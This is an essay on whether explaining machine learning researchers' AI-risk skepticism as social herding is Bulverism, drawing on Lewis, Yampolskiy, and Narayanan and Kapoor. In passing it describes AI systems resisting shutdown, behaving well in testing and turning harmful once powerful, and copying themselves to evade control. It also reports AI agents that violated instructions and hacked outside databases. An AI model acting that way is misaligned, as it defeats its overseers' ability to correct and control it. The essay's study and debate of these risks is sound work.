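# Herding explanations of machine learning skepticism about AI risk, and the charge of Bulverism

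## The social explanation of machine learning skepticism, and the objection to it

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and about why so many people in machine learning have doubted the danger. Some who fear a catastrophe say their colleagues never really weighed the case, and doubt it because respectable people in the field express doubt. Critics call this explanation Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how they came to their view instead of showing that it is false.

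Researchers who take the threat of catastrophe seriously argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system goals that are compatible with human survival. A system with other goals and greater abilities would compete with people for resources and resist attempts to shut it down. The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) gave a short version of this argument in the New Scientist article *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* He compared AI's possible effect on people with the effect of human intelligence on other species, many of which went extinct. He answered the objection that humans would keep control of AI as a tool by saying that many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1% chance of escaping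 and killing everyone.

Machine learning skeptics are machine learning researchers who doubt or dismiss the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. For a long time, many of them did not argue against it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they polled experts partly because such issues were "ignored or considered science fiction" in some quarters.

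A herding diagnosis is the claim that members of a group hold or voice a view mainly because others do, or because dissent would hurt them, rather than because they weighed the arguments. Researchers concerned about AI risk have offered several such diagnoses of skepticism in machine learning. Three of them, from 2017, 2022 and 2023, differ enough that they need to be discussed separately.

### Three diagnoses

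The oldest of these explanations comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he notes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people walk out when they hear an alarm and will sit through smoke if those around them do, as students did in a 1968 experiment. He argues that the alarm makes it socially safe to react: "The reluctance to act is the reluctance to be seen looking foolish". He expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because people will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself.

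Yudkowsky gives readers a way to check this on themselves. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and you want more evidence before doing anything. Then suppose everyone else on Earth holds the same estimate and agrees on the right response. Yudkowsky argues that if you no longer want to wait, the probability was never your reason for waiting, since it hasn't changed.

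Yudkowsky's main evidence about researchers is an anecdote from a conference panel. Famous AI researchers on stage mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others kept quiet. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers: a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and high scores on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the earlier confidence was not based on any model of progress, but was "socially desirable verbal behavior" meant to dampen hype and win applause.

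The silence does suggest that the panelists had no forecast ready, but it is weaker evidence about their motives. Yudkowsky says that anyone who can rule things out for ten years should find two years easy. Ruling out AGI for ten years does rule it out for two, but the panel struggled with a much harder question, which was to identify the *least* impressive thing still out of reach.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 presenters at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Respondents were asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. A random subset was asked instead when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky attributes the gap to people being unable to estimate the date and sensing which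 answer is welcome. The gap shows that the estimates were unreliable, but it doesn't single out social pressure as the reason.

Yudkowsky was also writing mostly about whether AGI is near enough to justify work on its dangers now. His explanation largely does not apply to skeptics who expect AGI soon but think it will be harmless.

By 2022 a broader version was circulating on web forums used by concerned researchers. Its proponents argued that the core problem was the slow spread of information within the field. In their account, researchers who became worried did not speak up about it to their colleagues, because AGI sounded weird, because colleagues might hear an attack on the field, and because most scientists were not used to the idea of holding back a technology over its long-term effects. The proponents denied that the core problem was informed disagreement, a clash of values, a shortage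 of written arguments or even self-interest. They argued against self-interest on the grounds that machine learning researchers could discuss AGI far more than they did without coming close to losing their jobs.

Proponents added a list of habits by which, they thought, researchers avoid the subject:

- keeping quiet and attending to something else;
- turning the conversation to whether "AGI" is a good term;
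- describing the long-term effects of AI only vaguely, or through familiar goals such as curing cancer;
- placing the huge effects "someday", without dates or probabilities;
- insisting that change will come gradually, over many years;
- saying that forecasting is not a scientist's job;
- calling it irresponsible even to raise the matter.

Proponents traced these habits to two conflicting desires. Researchers want AI to sound important, since that makes their work important, but they also want to sound sober, which is very hard when describing concretely where AI might lead. Proponents therefore recommended bluntness, arguing that the subject would stop being strange if enough people said what they privately thought.

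The list of evasions includes changing the subject, which is clearly evasive, but also "Change will come gradually", which is a forecast that a person can hold for reasons. Calling that forecast an evasion assumes the reasons are poor. Proponents of the social explanation did think they were poor, because they believed the gradual picture failed as soon as anyone discussed it in detail. That judgment needs an argument about AI, which a theory about researchers' nervousness cannot provide.

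Krueger's article, which the print magazine carried as *Facing AI Extinction*, is the shortest of the three and the most personal. Before deep learning took off in 2012, he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he did not worry much because he "figured researchers must have good reasons" for their calm. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their aims to tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders revived the worry, insiders were too quick to call them ignorant, and Krueger thinks the insiders often knew less, at least about the arguments for extinction risk.

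### How general AI lost its respectability

All three accounts rely on a claim about professional norms. AI research went through two long slumps, roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, which people in the field call AI winters. In 1984 Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two veterans of the earlier slump, warned that enthusiasm had again exceeded results. They described a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, which leads to funding cuts and then the end of serious research. The AI industry began to collapse three years later. People who lived through this learned that grand promises could cost a whole field its funding.

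Nils Nilsson, one of the field's older figures, reported hearing colleagues say "let us not risk losing our respectability" now that AI had made solid progress, in a passage that the programmer Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website. He thought this caution had pushed researchers away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence, and toward "weak AI", tools that assist human thought. His account is useful evidence of the norm because he was complaining about lost ambition, not neglected danger, and did not need the norm to explain anyone's doubts about extinction.

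The norm against discussing AGI outlasted the AI winters, especially in universities. In 2022, people inside the field still compared AGI to nuclear fusion, a topic with a long record of overpromising that careful academics avoided. The norm had weakened somewhat in industry, where Sam Altman of OpenAI was posting about AGI and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was discussing a path to human-level AI. Risk was even harder to raise than AGI. The 2021 call for papers for NeurIPS, a top machine learning conference, listed AI safety as one keyword under the social aspects of machine learning, and by a hand count about 2% of the papers were on safety.

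A low count is consistent with researchers being afraid to work on safety, but also with their thinking it unimportant. Some of what looks like etiquette also has a rationale. Machine learning advances by turning a problem into a measurable score and then improving the score. Extinction risk cannot be scored this way because, as Krueger concedes, no safe experiment can settle whether a system would kill everyone. A discipline that trusts only what it can measure will neglect such a danger even if nobody in it fears embarrassment. A field with a history of broken promises is also not foolish to discount dramatic forecasts, including gloomy ones.

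### Who doubts and who worries in late 2026

The diagnoses describe a field in which talk of extinction marked a person as an outsider. That description was already imperfect by the time Krueger wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

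By the autumn of 2026, researchers concerned about AI risk held some of the most prominent positions in the field. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, publicly accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies deep learning, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, 2026, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board the same month. He saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control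 "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

LeCun remains the best-known skeptic. He has since left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Other skeptics are more guarded. According to Mediafax (2026), in *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, worries about unreliable AI in nuclear operations but objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence.

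There is little evidence about ordinary researchers this late in the year. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published AI or machine learning papers online in early October. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same poll, reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The sample is small, and a "major risk" need not mean extinction. Still, given these answers, it would be hard to maintain that people in the field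 cannot voice worry. The diagnoses are now more plausible as claims about machine learning before about 2023, or about particular departments and companies today, than about the whole profession.

### Three mechanisms under one name

"Herding" covers at least three processes, and the diagnoses slide between them.

An informational cascade is a sequence in which people copy earlier choices because these seem to carry more information than their own evidence. Imagine researchers who start with no leaning and announce in turn whether AI is dangerous, each after a private study that gets the answer right two times in three. If the first two say "safe", the third should say "safe" even when her own study pointed to danger, since two verdicts outweigh one, and so should everyone after her. If AI is dangerous, the first two will both get it wrong one time in nine, and everyone after them will repeat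 the mistake. All of them are sincere, and none is acting out of fear. Krueger's early trust in his seniors was deference of this kind, although one person's deference is only one step in a cascade.

The main mechanism in the 2022 diagnosis is reputational silence, which is hiding a view because voicing it would mean losing standing, funding or a job. For example, a doctoral student who fears an AI catastrophe might leave it out of her grant application because she expects the reviewers to think she is a crank.

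In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt a view but wrongly think that most others hold it. For example, in a seminar where everyone is lost, nobody asks a question because each listener assumes the others are silent because they understand. Yudkowsky uses the term for the people sitting in the smoke, and he applies the same idea to AI researchers when he describes them glancing sideways at one another.

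Reputational silence can produce pluralistic ignorance, but only if enough people keep quiet. In a department of fifty, three worried researchers may hide their fears while the other forty-seven are as unworried as they look. Most apparent skeptics are not skeptics under pluralistic ignorance, whereas those in a cascade believe what they say because they treat other people's opinions as evidence.

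### The objection

Critics of these explanations make two charges, and the word "Bulverism" tends to blur them together.

One is evasion of the object-level debate, which is about whether AI is dangerous. A herding diagnosis instead explains why people believe what they do about that danger. At most it supplies higher-order evidence, which concerns the reliability of the process that produced a belief rather than the belief's subject. A researcher can adopt a true opinion merely because her colleagues hold it. So a concerned researcher who explains LeCun's confidence by the culture of his field has not yet addressed whether LeCun is mistaken. If the researcher treats the explanation as settling that question, he has skipped the argument he needed to make.

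The other charge is that the diagnosis is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Skeptics' silence can be read as fear, their speaking up as a performance for their peers, and a change of mind as a sign that the taboo is lifting. Critics can point to Yudkowsky's panel, where he took both the confident talk and the silence after his question as signs of the same thing. He also predicted that heads of major AI groups would still be publishing dismissals when AGI was nearly complete, so a believer in the diagnosis would see a new dismissal in 2026 as further confirmation.

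The charges of unfalsifiability and evasion are separate, and either could hold without the other. If an anonymous poll found researchers far more worried than they sound in public, the diagnosis would have passed a test it could have failed, so it would be falsifiable. But the hidden worries might still be mistaken, and the charge of evasion would stand. If a concerned researcher instead answered every skeptical argument on its merits and only then offered a theory of why his colleagues resisted, he would not have evaded anything, but his theory might still be unfalsifiable.

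## What Bulverism is and when explaining a belief is a fallacy

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, coined the word "Bulverism" in an essay complaining about people who skip the arguing when they disagree. According to a reader's comment beneath A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, he published a short version in the magazine *Time and Tide* in March 1941. The comment says he read a longer version in February 1944 to the Oxford Socratic Club, where Christians and unbelievers debated, and that it appeared in print that June.

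In the essay, reprinted in *God in the Dock*, Lewis imagines a hundred people who all think Elizabeth I was a great queen. A Freudian attributes their opinion to a mother complex. If they also praise freedom, a Marxist attributes that to the money they make under free markets. Lewis asks both critics whether such influences taint all thinking or only some, and whether a tainted thought is therefore untrue. If all thinking is tainted and taint makes it untrue, Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too. If taint doesn't make a thought untrue, it discredits no one's beliefs. The remaining possibility is that only some thoughts are tainted, and then the critics need a way to tell which. They can't tell by checking which beliefs people wish were true, because some of those beliefs are true.

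Lewis gives the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, Lewis says, studying the man's psychology will never settle whether he is right, and your only chance of finding out is to work through the sum yourself. The man's wishes become relevant only if you find a mistake, which they may then help explain.

The name comes from a joke about Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel realizes that he never needs to refute anybody again, because he can win by assuming that his opponent is wrong and explaining why he made the error. But the father is right, because the third side is a straight line and so the shortest path between its ends. The theorem would still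 be true even if the mother were right about why he says it, as she might be.

Lewis concludes from these cases that a critic should first show that a belief is wrong, and may then explain how someone came to hold it.

Commenters on the philosophy blog Dangerous Idea (2010) argued about whether a writer must refute a belief before explaining it. They were discussing *The Christian Delusion*, a book attacking Christianity. One of them called it a logical mistake to explain how people come to hold false religious beliefs before arguing that the beliefs are false, though he admitted that the book made such arguments later and that he might sound pedantic. Logically, he was being pedantic, because an argument's place in a book doesn't affect its strength. A better test is to remove the explanation and see whether the case against the belief still stands. If nothing remains, the author has committed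 Bulverism.

### Its neighbors

Logicians have other names for mistakes close to this one, and the differences matter when someone levels the charge at a herding diagnosis.

The genetic fallacy, the broadest of these, is judging a belief merely by where it came from. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects it with the distinction between how someone arrives at an idea and what justifies it, which philosophers have widely accepted since Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938. People can commit the fallacy without making any claim about a believer's psychology. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking bans. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking to cancer, and when Western countries later considered bans of their own, the tobacco industry could bring up that history without claiming that supporters of a ban had secret motives.

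In a circumstantial ad hominem, someone rejects a position because it suits the interests of whoever holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of studies in which industrialists find that pollution from their own factories is within the law. The studies are self-serving but may still be sound. According to the paper *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, textbooks also put accusations of dogmatic bias in this category.

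The philosopher Antony Flew described a subject/motive shift, in which people who should be discussing whether a claim is true instead discuss why others make it. This changes the topic, and it needn't include a verdict on the claim.

A Bulverist assumes that a belief is false instead of arguing that it is. The tobacco lobbyists offered a reason against smoking bans, though a terrible one, whereas Bulver's mother assumes that her husband is wrong and explains only why he believes what he does.

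A researcher concerned about AI risk can make any of these mistakes. If he argues that AI must be dangerous because his colleagues merely picked up their lack of concern from their supervisors, he commits the genetic fallacy. If he rejects a skeptic's forecast because the skeptic owns shares in an AI company, he commits a circumstantial ad hominem. If someone asks him whether the forecast is right and he talks about conference culture, he has changed the subject. He becomes a Bulverist when he treats it as settled that the skeptics are wrong and writes at length about what led them to their view, without ever identifying a mistake in it.

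### When nobody can redo the sum

Lewis's example suits his rule because anyone who can add can check the man's accounts in an evening at most. The rule would fit less well if the ledgers had burned and you had only an accountant's word that the balance was large.

You now have good reason to ask why he says so. He may not have seen the ledgers, he may earn more when he reports a larger figure, or he may just be repeating what the previous accountant told him, in which case their two reports count as one. If any of these is true, you lose his word as a reason to think the balance was large, and you are back to whatever you would have believed if he had said nothing. That doesn't show that the balance was small.

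Taken strictly, Lewis's rule would forbid these questions until you had shown that the accountant was wrong, which you can't do because the ledgers are gone. So the rule fits cases where the reasons can be inspected, but not every case in which people ask where a belief came from.

Lewis knew how much people depend on the word of others. According to the club secretary's notes on the end of his talk, he said that ordinary people once accepted the findings of mystics and philosophers, and that "we must either believe the seers or scale those heights ourselves." He didn't connect this with Bulverism, but anyone who has to decide which seers to believe will want to know the origins of their views.

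Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can produce a valid argument, and an honest person can reason badly. You have to rely on the speaker for testimony, but you can examine an argument's premises and steps yourself, whoever wrote them down.

Most of what people say about AI risk lies somewhere between the bank sum and the burned ledgers. A skeptic might argue that today's training methods will stop producing gains well before machines match people, so there is time to prepare. You can check for yourself whether the conclusion follows from the premise. Unless you work in the field, you probably can't check the premise itself, and you may accept it because the skeptic has spent twenty years training neural networks. You are then relying on the skeptic's testimony, and a herding diagnosis could make you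 trust the premise less, but it wouldn't affect whether the conclusion follows.

### When origins count

*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) describes when the history of a belief bears on whether it is true. Suppose you believe the cat is on the mat because you saw it there in good light from a few feet away. Seeing things under those conditions almost always produces true beliefs, so the origin of this belief is an excellent reason to accept it.

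This is hard to reconcile with a contrast Lewis draws later in his essay between causes, which he calls mindless events, and reasons, which come from axioms and inferences. He says that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with only causes, and that a belief with only causes is worthless. But the cat on the mat is a cause of your belief, and that cause makes the belief more trustworthy. It is more useful to ask whether the cause has any connection with the truth.

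Klement finds that a belief's origin can support it much more easily than refute it. An unreliable method usually produces true and false beliefs at random. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the method that produced it is wrong more often than right. Such methods are rare, but Klement's examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

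This strictly limits what a herding explanation can show. If machine learning researchers are calm about AI because they copy one another, they would be calm whether AI were harmless or deadly, so their calm is weak evidence either way. To conclude from their herding that AI is dangerous, you would have to show that they tend to copy the wrong answer, which conformity alone doesn't establish.

Klement also describes a kind of argument that starts from the bare fact that people believe something. He imagines feeling sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He knows that he rarely picks up such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that he read it somewhere reliable, and he concludes that it is probably true. The appeal to expert opinion on AI works the same way:

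- Most machine learning researchers do not expect AI to cause a catastrophe.
- The best explanation is that they understand the technology and see no such danger in it.
- So there is probably no such danger.

Someone who argues like this has made the origin of the belief part of the case, so critics may dispute that origin. Klement's example is an argument that Christianity must be historically true because so many people have accepted it for so long. A critic may reply that wishful thinking or "simply pressure to conform" explains the acceptance better. Klement says that this reply isn't a fallacy, though he doesn't say that it succeeds. He says that at most it removes one argument for Christianity without showing that Christianity is false. The same applies to a herding explanation aimed at the second line above. If correct, it removes that support for the conclusion but leaves open whether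 AI is dangerous.

In another of his examples, a mathematician has just finished a long proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether she has really proved it. She reassures herself that she rarely makes mistakes. Then a friend points out that she wrote the proof under great stress and pressure to publish. This gives her less reason to rely on her track record, but it doesn't change whether the proof is valid. A colleague who reads the proof line by line can ignore her stress.

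The social cause of a belief cannot weaken an argument someone has stated for it, but it can be a reason to give their opinion less weight. Skeptics of AI risk have offered both arguments and appeals to opinion. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Dubhashi and Lappin, who in 2017 called the chance of runaway machine intelligence "exceedingly small" and added that most leading AI researchers agreed. Because that addition appeals to the researchers' opinion, it is relevant to reply that they may be herding. The paper also quotes Yann LeCun, who argues that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into machines. Telling LeCun that he absorbed this view from his colleagues would not answer his argument. A reply would have to argue, as Yampolskiy does in a sentence, that such drives appear without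 anybody building them in.

### Four uses of a diagnosis

People put explanations of other people's beliefs to at least four uses, and only one of them is Bulverism.

They may use the explanation to *replace a refutation*, which is the evasion that Lewis was attacking.

An explanation can also *follow a refutation*. Lewis allows you to talk about the man's wishes once you have found the error in his accounts. Doing so adds nothing to the proof that he was wrong, but it can settle a reasonable worry about why so many clever people accept the skeptics' arguments if those arguments are as weak as you say. A good explanation makes it less likely that you have missed something.

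To *discount testimony* is to treat someone's word as weaker evidence because of how they came to hold or express the view. The explanation of how they did so may come before any refutation, as it did with the burned ledgers. It is legitimate only if somebody is relying on the testimony and there is evidence that the explanation is true. Someone who discounts the experts' opinion in this way then has to rely more on the arguments about AI.

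The last use is *planning how to persuade*. A doctor who wants to raise vaccination rates needs to know whether parents stay away because of rumors, cost or opening hours. She has already established that vaccines work without relying on those reasons. Concerned researchers who tell colleagues to speak bluntly about AI are often doing this kind of planning. It is harmless in itself, but it assumes that the audience is mistaken, and people focused on strategy can easily forget that they still need to argue for that assumption.

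### Yampolskiy's skeptics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses his explanations in all four ways in one paper. *AI Risk Skepticism* surveys the doubters and compares them with people who deny climate change. His definition of "AI risk denial," taken from the language used about climate, includes "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk." But he says "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He also calls the skeptics very smart and ethical people who are making a great mistake.

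He gives the causes of the skeptics' mistake before addressing their arguments. He writes that some skeptics have no training in AI safety, while others are experts in the wrong field, such as computer vision. Some haven't read the literature or have encountered only weak versions of the case for AI risk. He adds that many have careers, funding and stock options that depend on AI development continuing unhindered, and he compares the industry to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe.

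Yampolskiy gives the causes of skepticism before the objections, which is the wrong order by Lewis's rule, but he does better on the test of striking out the explanation. He lists some thirty-five objections in six groups and replies to most of them, and several of the replies work without any psychology. To people who say that AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, he answers that the argument for danger doesn't depend on machines having experiences. To people who say we can always turn a bad system off, he answers that computer viruses are far less capable and already hard to turn off. These replies are short and a skeptic could dispute them, but they do address the objections. Where he explains skeptics' mistakes after giving replies like these, he follows Lewis's rule.

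In other places, Yampolskiy explains why people hold a view instead of showing that it is wrong. When AI companies doubt safety methods that their competitors developed, he writes that such "motivated skepticism should be dismissed." But a company with a motive to find fault with a rival's method may still have found a real fault. He also lists six objections under the heading "Biased Objections", including the claim that safety work slows developers down and makes their projects less competitive. Calling that claim biased doesn't show whether it is true. Near the end, he says that "it is difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best literature and stay unconvinced. This implies that something is wrong with readers who have studied it and remain unconvinced, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

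Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when he discounts testimony. He points out that an expert on cement is not automatically an expert on where to put the emergency exits. If someone cites a famous computer vision researcher as an authority on whether AI could escape human control, it is fair to ask what the researcher knows about that and to mention the researcher's stock options as a possible source of bias.

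His last sections, on persuasion, fit poorly with what came before. He recommends that people who explain AI risk to a general audience mention credible figures such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Yet he had earlier complained that the public listens to people without the right expertise, and pointed out that we happily ignore business executives' views on cancer. He also passes on a list of ways to prevent misinformation about superintelligence, which he thinks would help against skepticism too. One is to "create reputation costs". If that worked, some skeptics would be the ones keeping quiet to protect their reputations, and nobody could then take the field's agreement about danger at face value.

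Readers who discussed the preprint online objected most sharply to how it handles consensus. Yampolskiy says there is a broad consensus, in the AI safety community and beyond, that the risks need attention, and he defines denial as contradicting the scientific consensus. But when skeptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that this misrepresents researchers' views and is irrelevant anyway, since 2 + 2 = 5 "would still be wrong" even if every mathematician believed it. Critics said he can't appeal to consensus when it supports him and dismiss it when it doesn't. They also pointed out that a consensus among AI safety researchers is subject to selection bias, since people who think the danger is imaginary rarely go into the field.

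The critics are right about this. Yampolskiy could consistently hold a position close to the one he wanted, that expert agreement is evidence but can be outweighed. He would then have to count machine learning researchers' lack of alarm as evidence too, and ask how the members of each group came to agree. He asks this mainly about the skeptics, though he does say that safety researchers have their own biases and suggests that juries of scientists from outside the field weigh the evidence.

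### The weapon in the other hand

Lewis warned of Bulverism that "each side snatches it early as a weapon against the other," and he gave an example from arguments about Christianity. His opponents said that a comfortable parson had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in the next world. Lewis replied that a modern man has every reason to convince himself that nothing eternal stands behind the morality he is rejecting. Both sides could be right about the motives without showing whether Christianity is true.

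Skeptics of AI risk have for years explained their opponents' beliefs in the same way. Yampolskiy collects their descriptions of people like him, among them "crypto-religious". The comparison with religion applies the herding explanation to concerned researchers, treating them as something like an apocalyptic cult whose members expect doom because everyone around them does. In 2016 Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the alarm a "technopanic" and attributed it to "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". Calling Amodei "deluded", as LeCun did in 2026, presupposes that Amodei is wrong, but LeCun supports the claim with the argument about evolution.

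A more specific charge of opportunism is regulatory capture, the claim that AI companies talk about extinction because they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A large company could plausibly have this motive, which is a reason to give less weight to a chief executive's warnings when he offers no argument for them. The charge fits Coxon badly, since he had no obvious stake in Anthropic's regulatory advantage after he resigned.

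Yampolskiy writes in his acknowledgments that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished. Readers who discount a skeptic's reassurance because the skeptic holds stock options should treat Yampolskiy's claim that the danger is "undeniable" with similar caution. They should still judge his point about computer viruses on its merits.

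## Whether the diagnosis evades the skeptics' reasons

Written out in full, the charge that a herding diagnosis evades the debate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning skeptics have reasons for doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. A herding diagnosis does not address those reasons.
3. Whether a reason is good does not depend on why anyone holds it.
4. So a herding diagnosis leaves the case for skepticism as strong as it was.

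The conclusion follows if "the case for skepticism" means only the skeptics' arguments, but not if it also includes outsiders' trust in what researchers say.

### What reasoned skepticism looks like

The first premise could mean that some skeptics have published reasons for doubting the danger, or that most skeptics doubt it because of such reasons. The charge of evasion requires only the first, weaker claim, because anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to address the best arguments available, however few people hold them.

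The main recent case for skepticism is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that people will therefore lose control of it. In their view, the risk depends on a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, and organizations decide how much power to give it. They argue that organizations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. A cleverer system might behave well during testing and turn harmful once it had enough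 power, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. Some of their predictions could be refuted by events, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

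Narayanan doesn't like the label "skeptic". He told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them, but that many bottlenecks lie between rising capabilities and such effects. It is consistent to doubt the danger and support research on it, and doing so doesn't fit the picture of someone avoiding the subject to protect his reputation.

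Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made an earlier argument from human control in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They granted for the sake of argument that someone might build a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task. But they wrote that it would depend on people for electricity, chips and cables, and so would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only if machines also ran the mines, the shipping and the chip factories, and each major step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They thought extinction by a rogue AI was possible but extremely unlikely, and argued against making it a global priority because governments and researchers have limited money and attention.

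Skeptics outside the field give related reasons. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) is by two longtime critics of environmental doomsaying who claim no special knowledge of AI. They discuss the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents violated instructions and hacked into outside databases. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they think software can do terrible damage without volition. Conference norms in machine learning don't explain why these two hold this view.

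Some published skepticism offers fewer arguments to answer. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) attributes public alarm to an industry that has cultivated a myth of its own genius, and argues that the "real counter-argument" is about how people frame the debate rather than the probabilities. This might explain why people believe warnings about AI, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

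Concerned researchers had fewer developed skeptical arguments to answer when they first offered their diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many people share some version of their outlook but that nobody had spelled it out, perhaps because it seems like the default to those who hold it. If so, a researcher might say nothing about extinction because he sees no need to, just as he sees no need to argue that spreadsheets are safe, rather than out of fear.

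### Judging the arguments without their owners

A reader can assess arguments like these without asking what motivates the people who make them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues do this for three arguments common in the popular media in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They write each argument as numbered premises and ask whether the premises are true. They say it matters little or not at all who put the arguments forward.

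The Distraction Argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues consider four ways this could happen, including by increasing hype and investment. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. They conclude that there is little evidence of distraction, but concede that there may be some tradeoffs.

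The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so people can reduce the danger by working on those failings and have little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a serious danger might arise from the combined work of many researchers, none of whom did anything careless. A defender could say that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. People might also need to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most.

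The third argument is about checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places, so people could not count on denying it resources or switching it off. They find the earliest checkpoint, deciding not to build such a system, more promising. But this would require developers to recognize a dangerous system in advance and all hold back, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

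Risto Uuk, one of the coauthors, works at the Future of Life Institute. A critic could attribute the paper's conclusions to his job, but doesn't need to, because anyone can check every step of its argument.

A weakness of the reply about later checkpoints is that it relies on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. That definition makes it easy to believe that the system would find a way around its creators. This is a fair reply to Richards and colleagues, who had granted that a superintelligence might exist, but a poor one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent and doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

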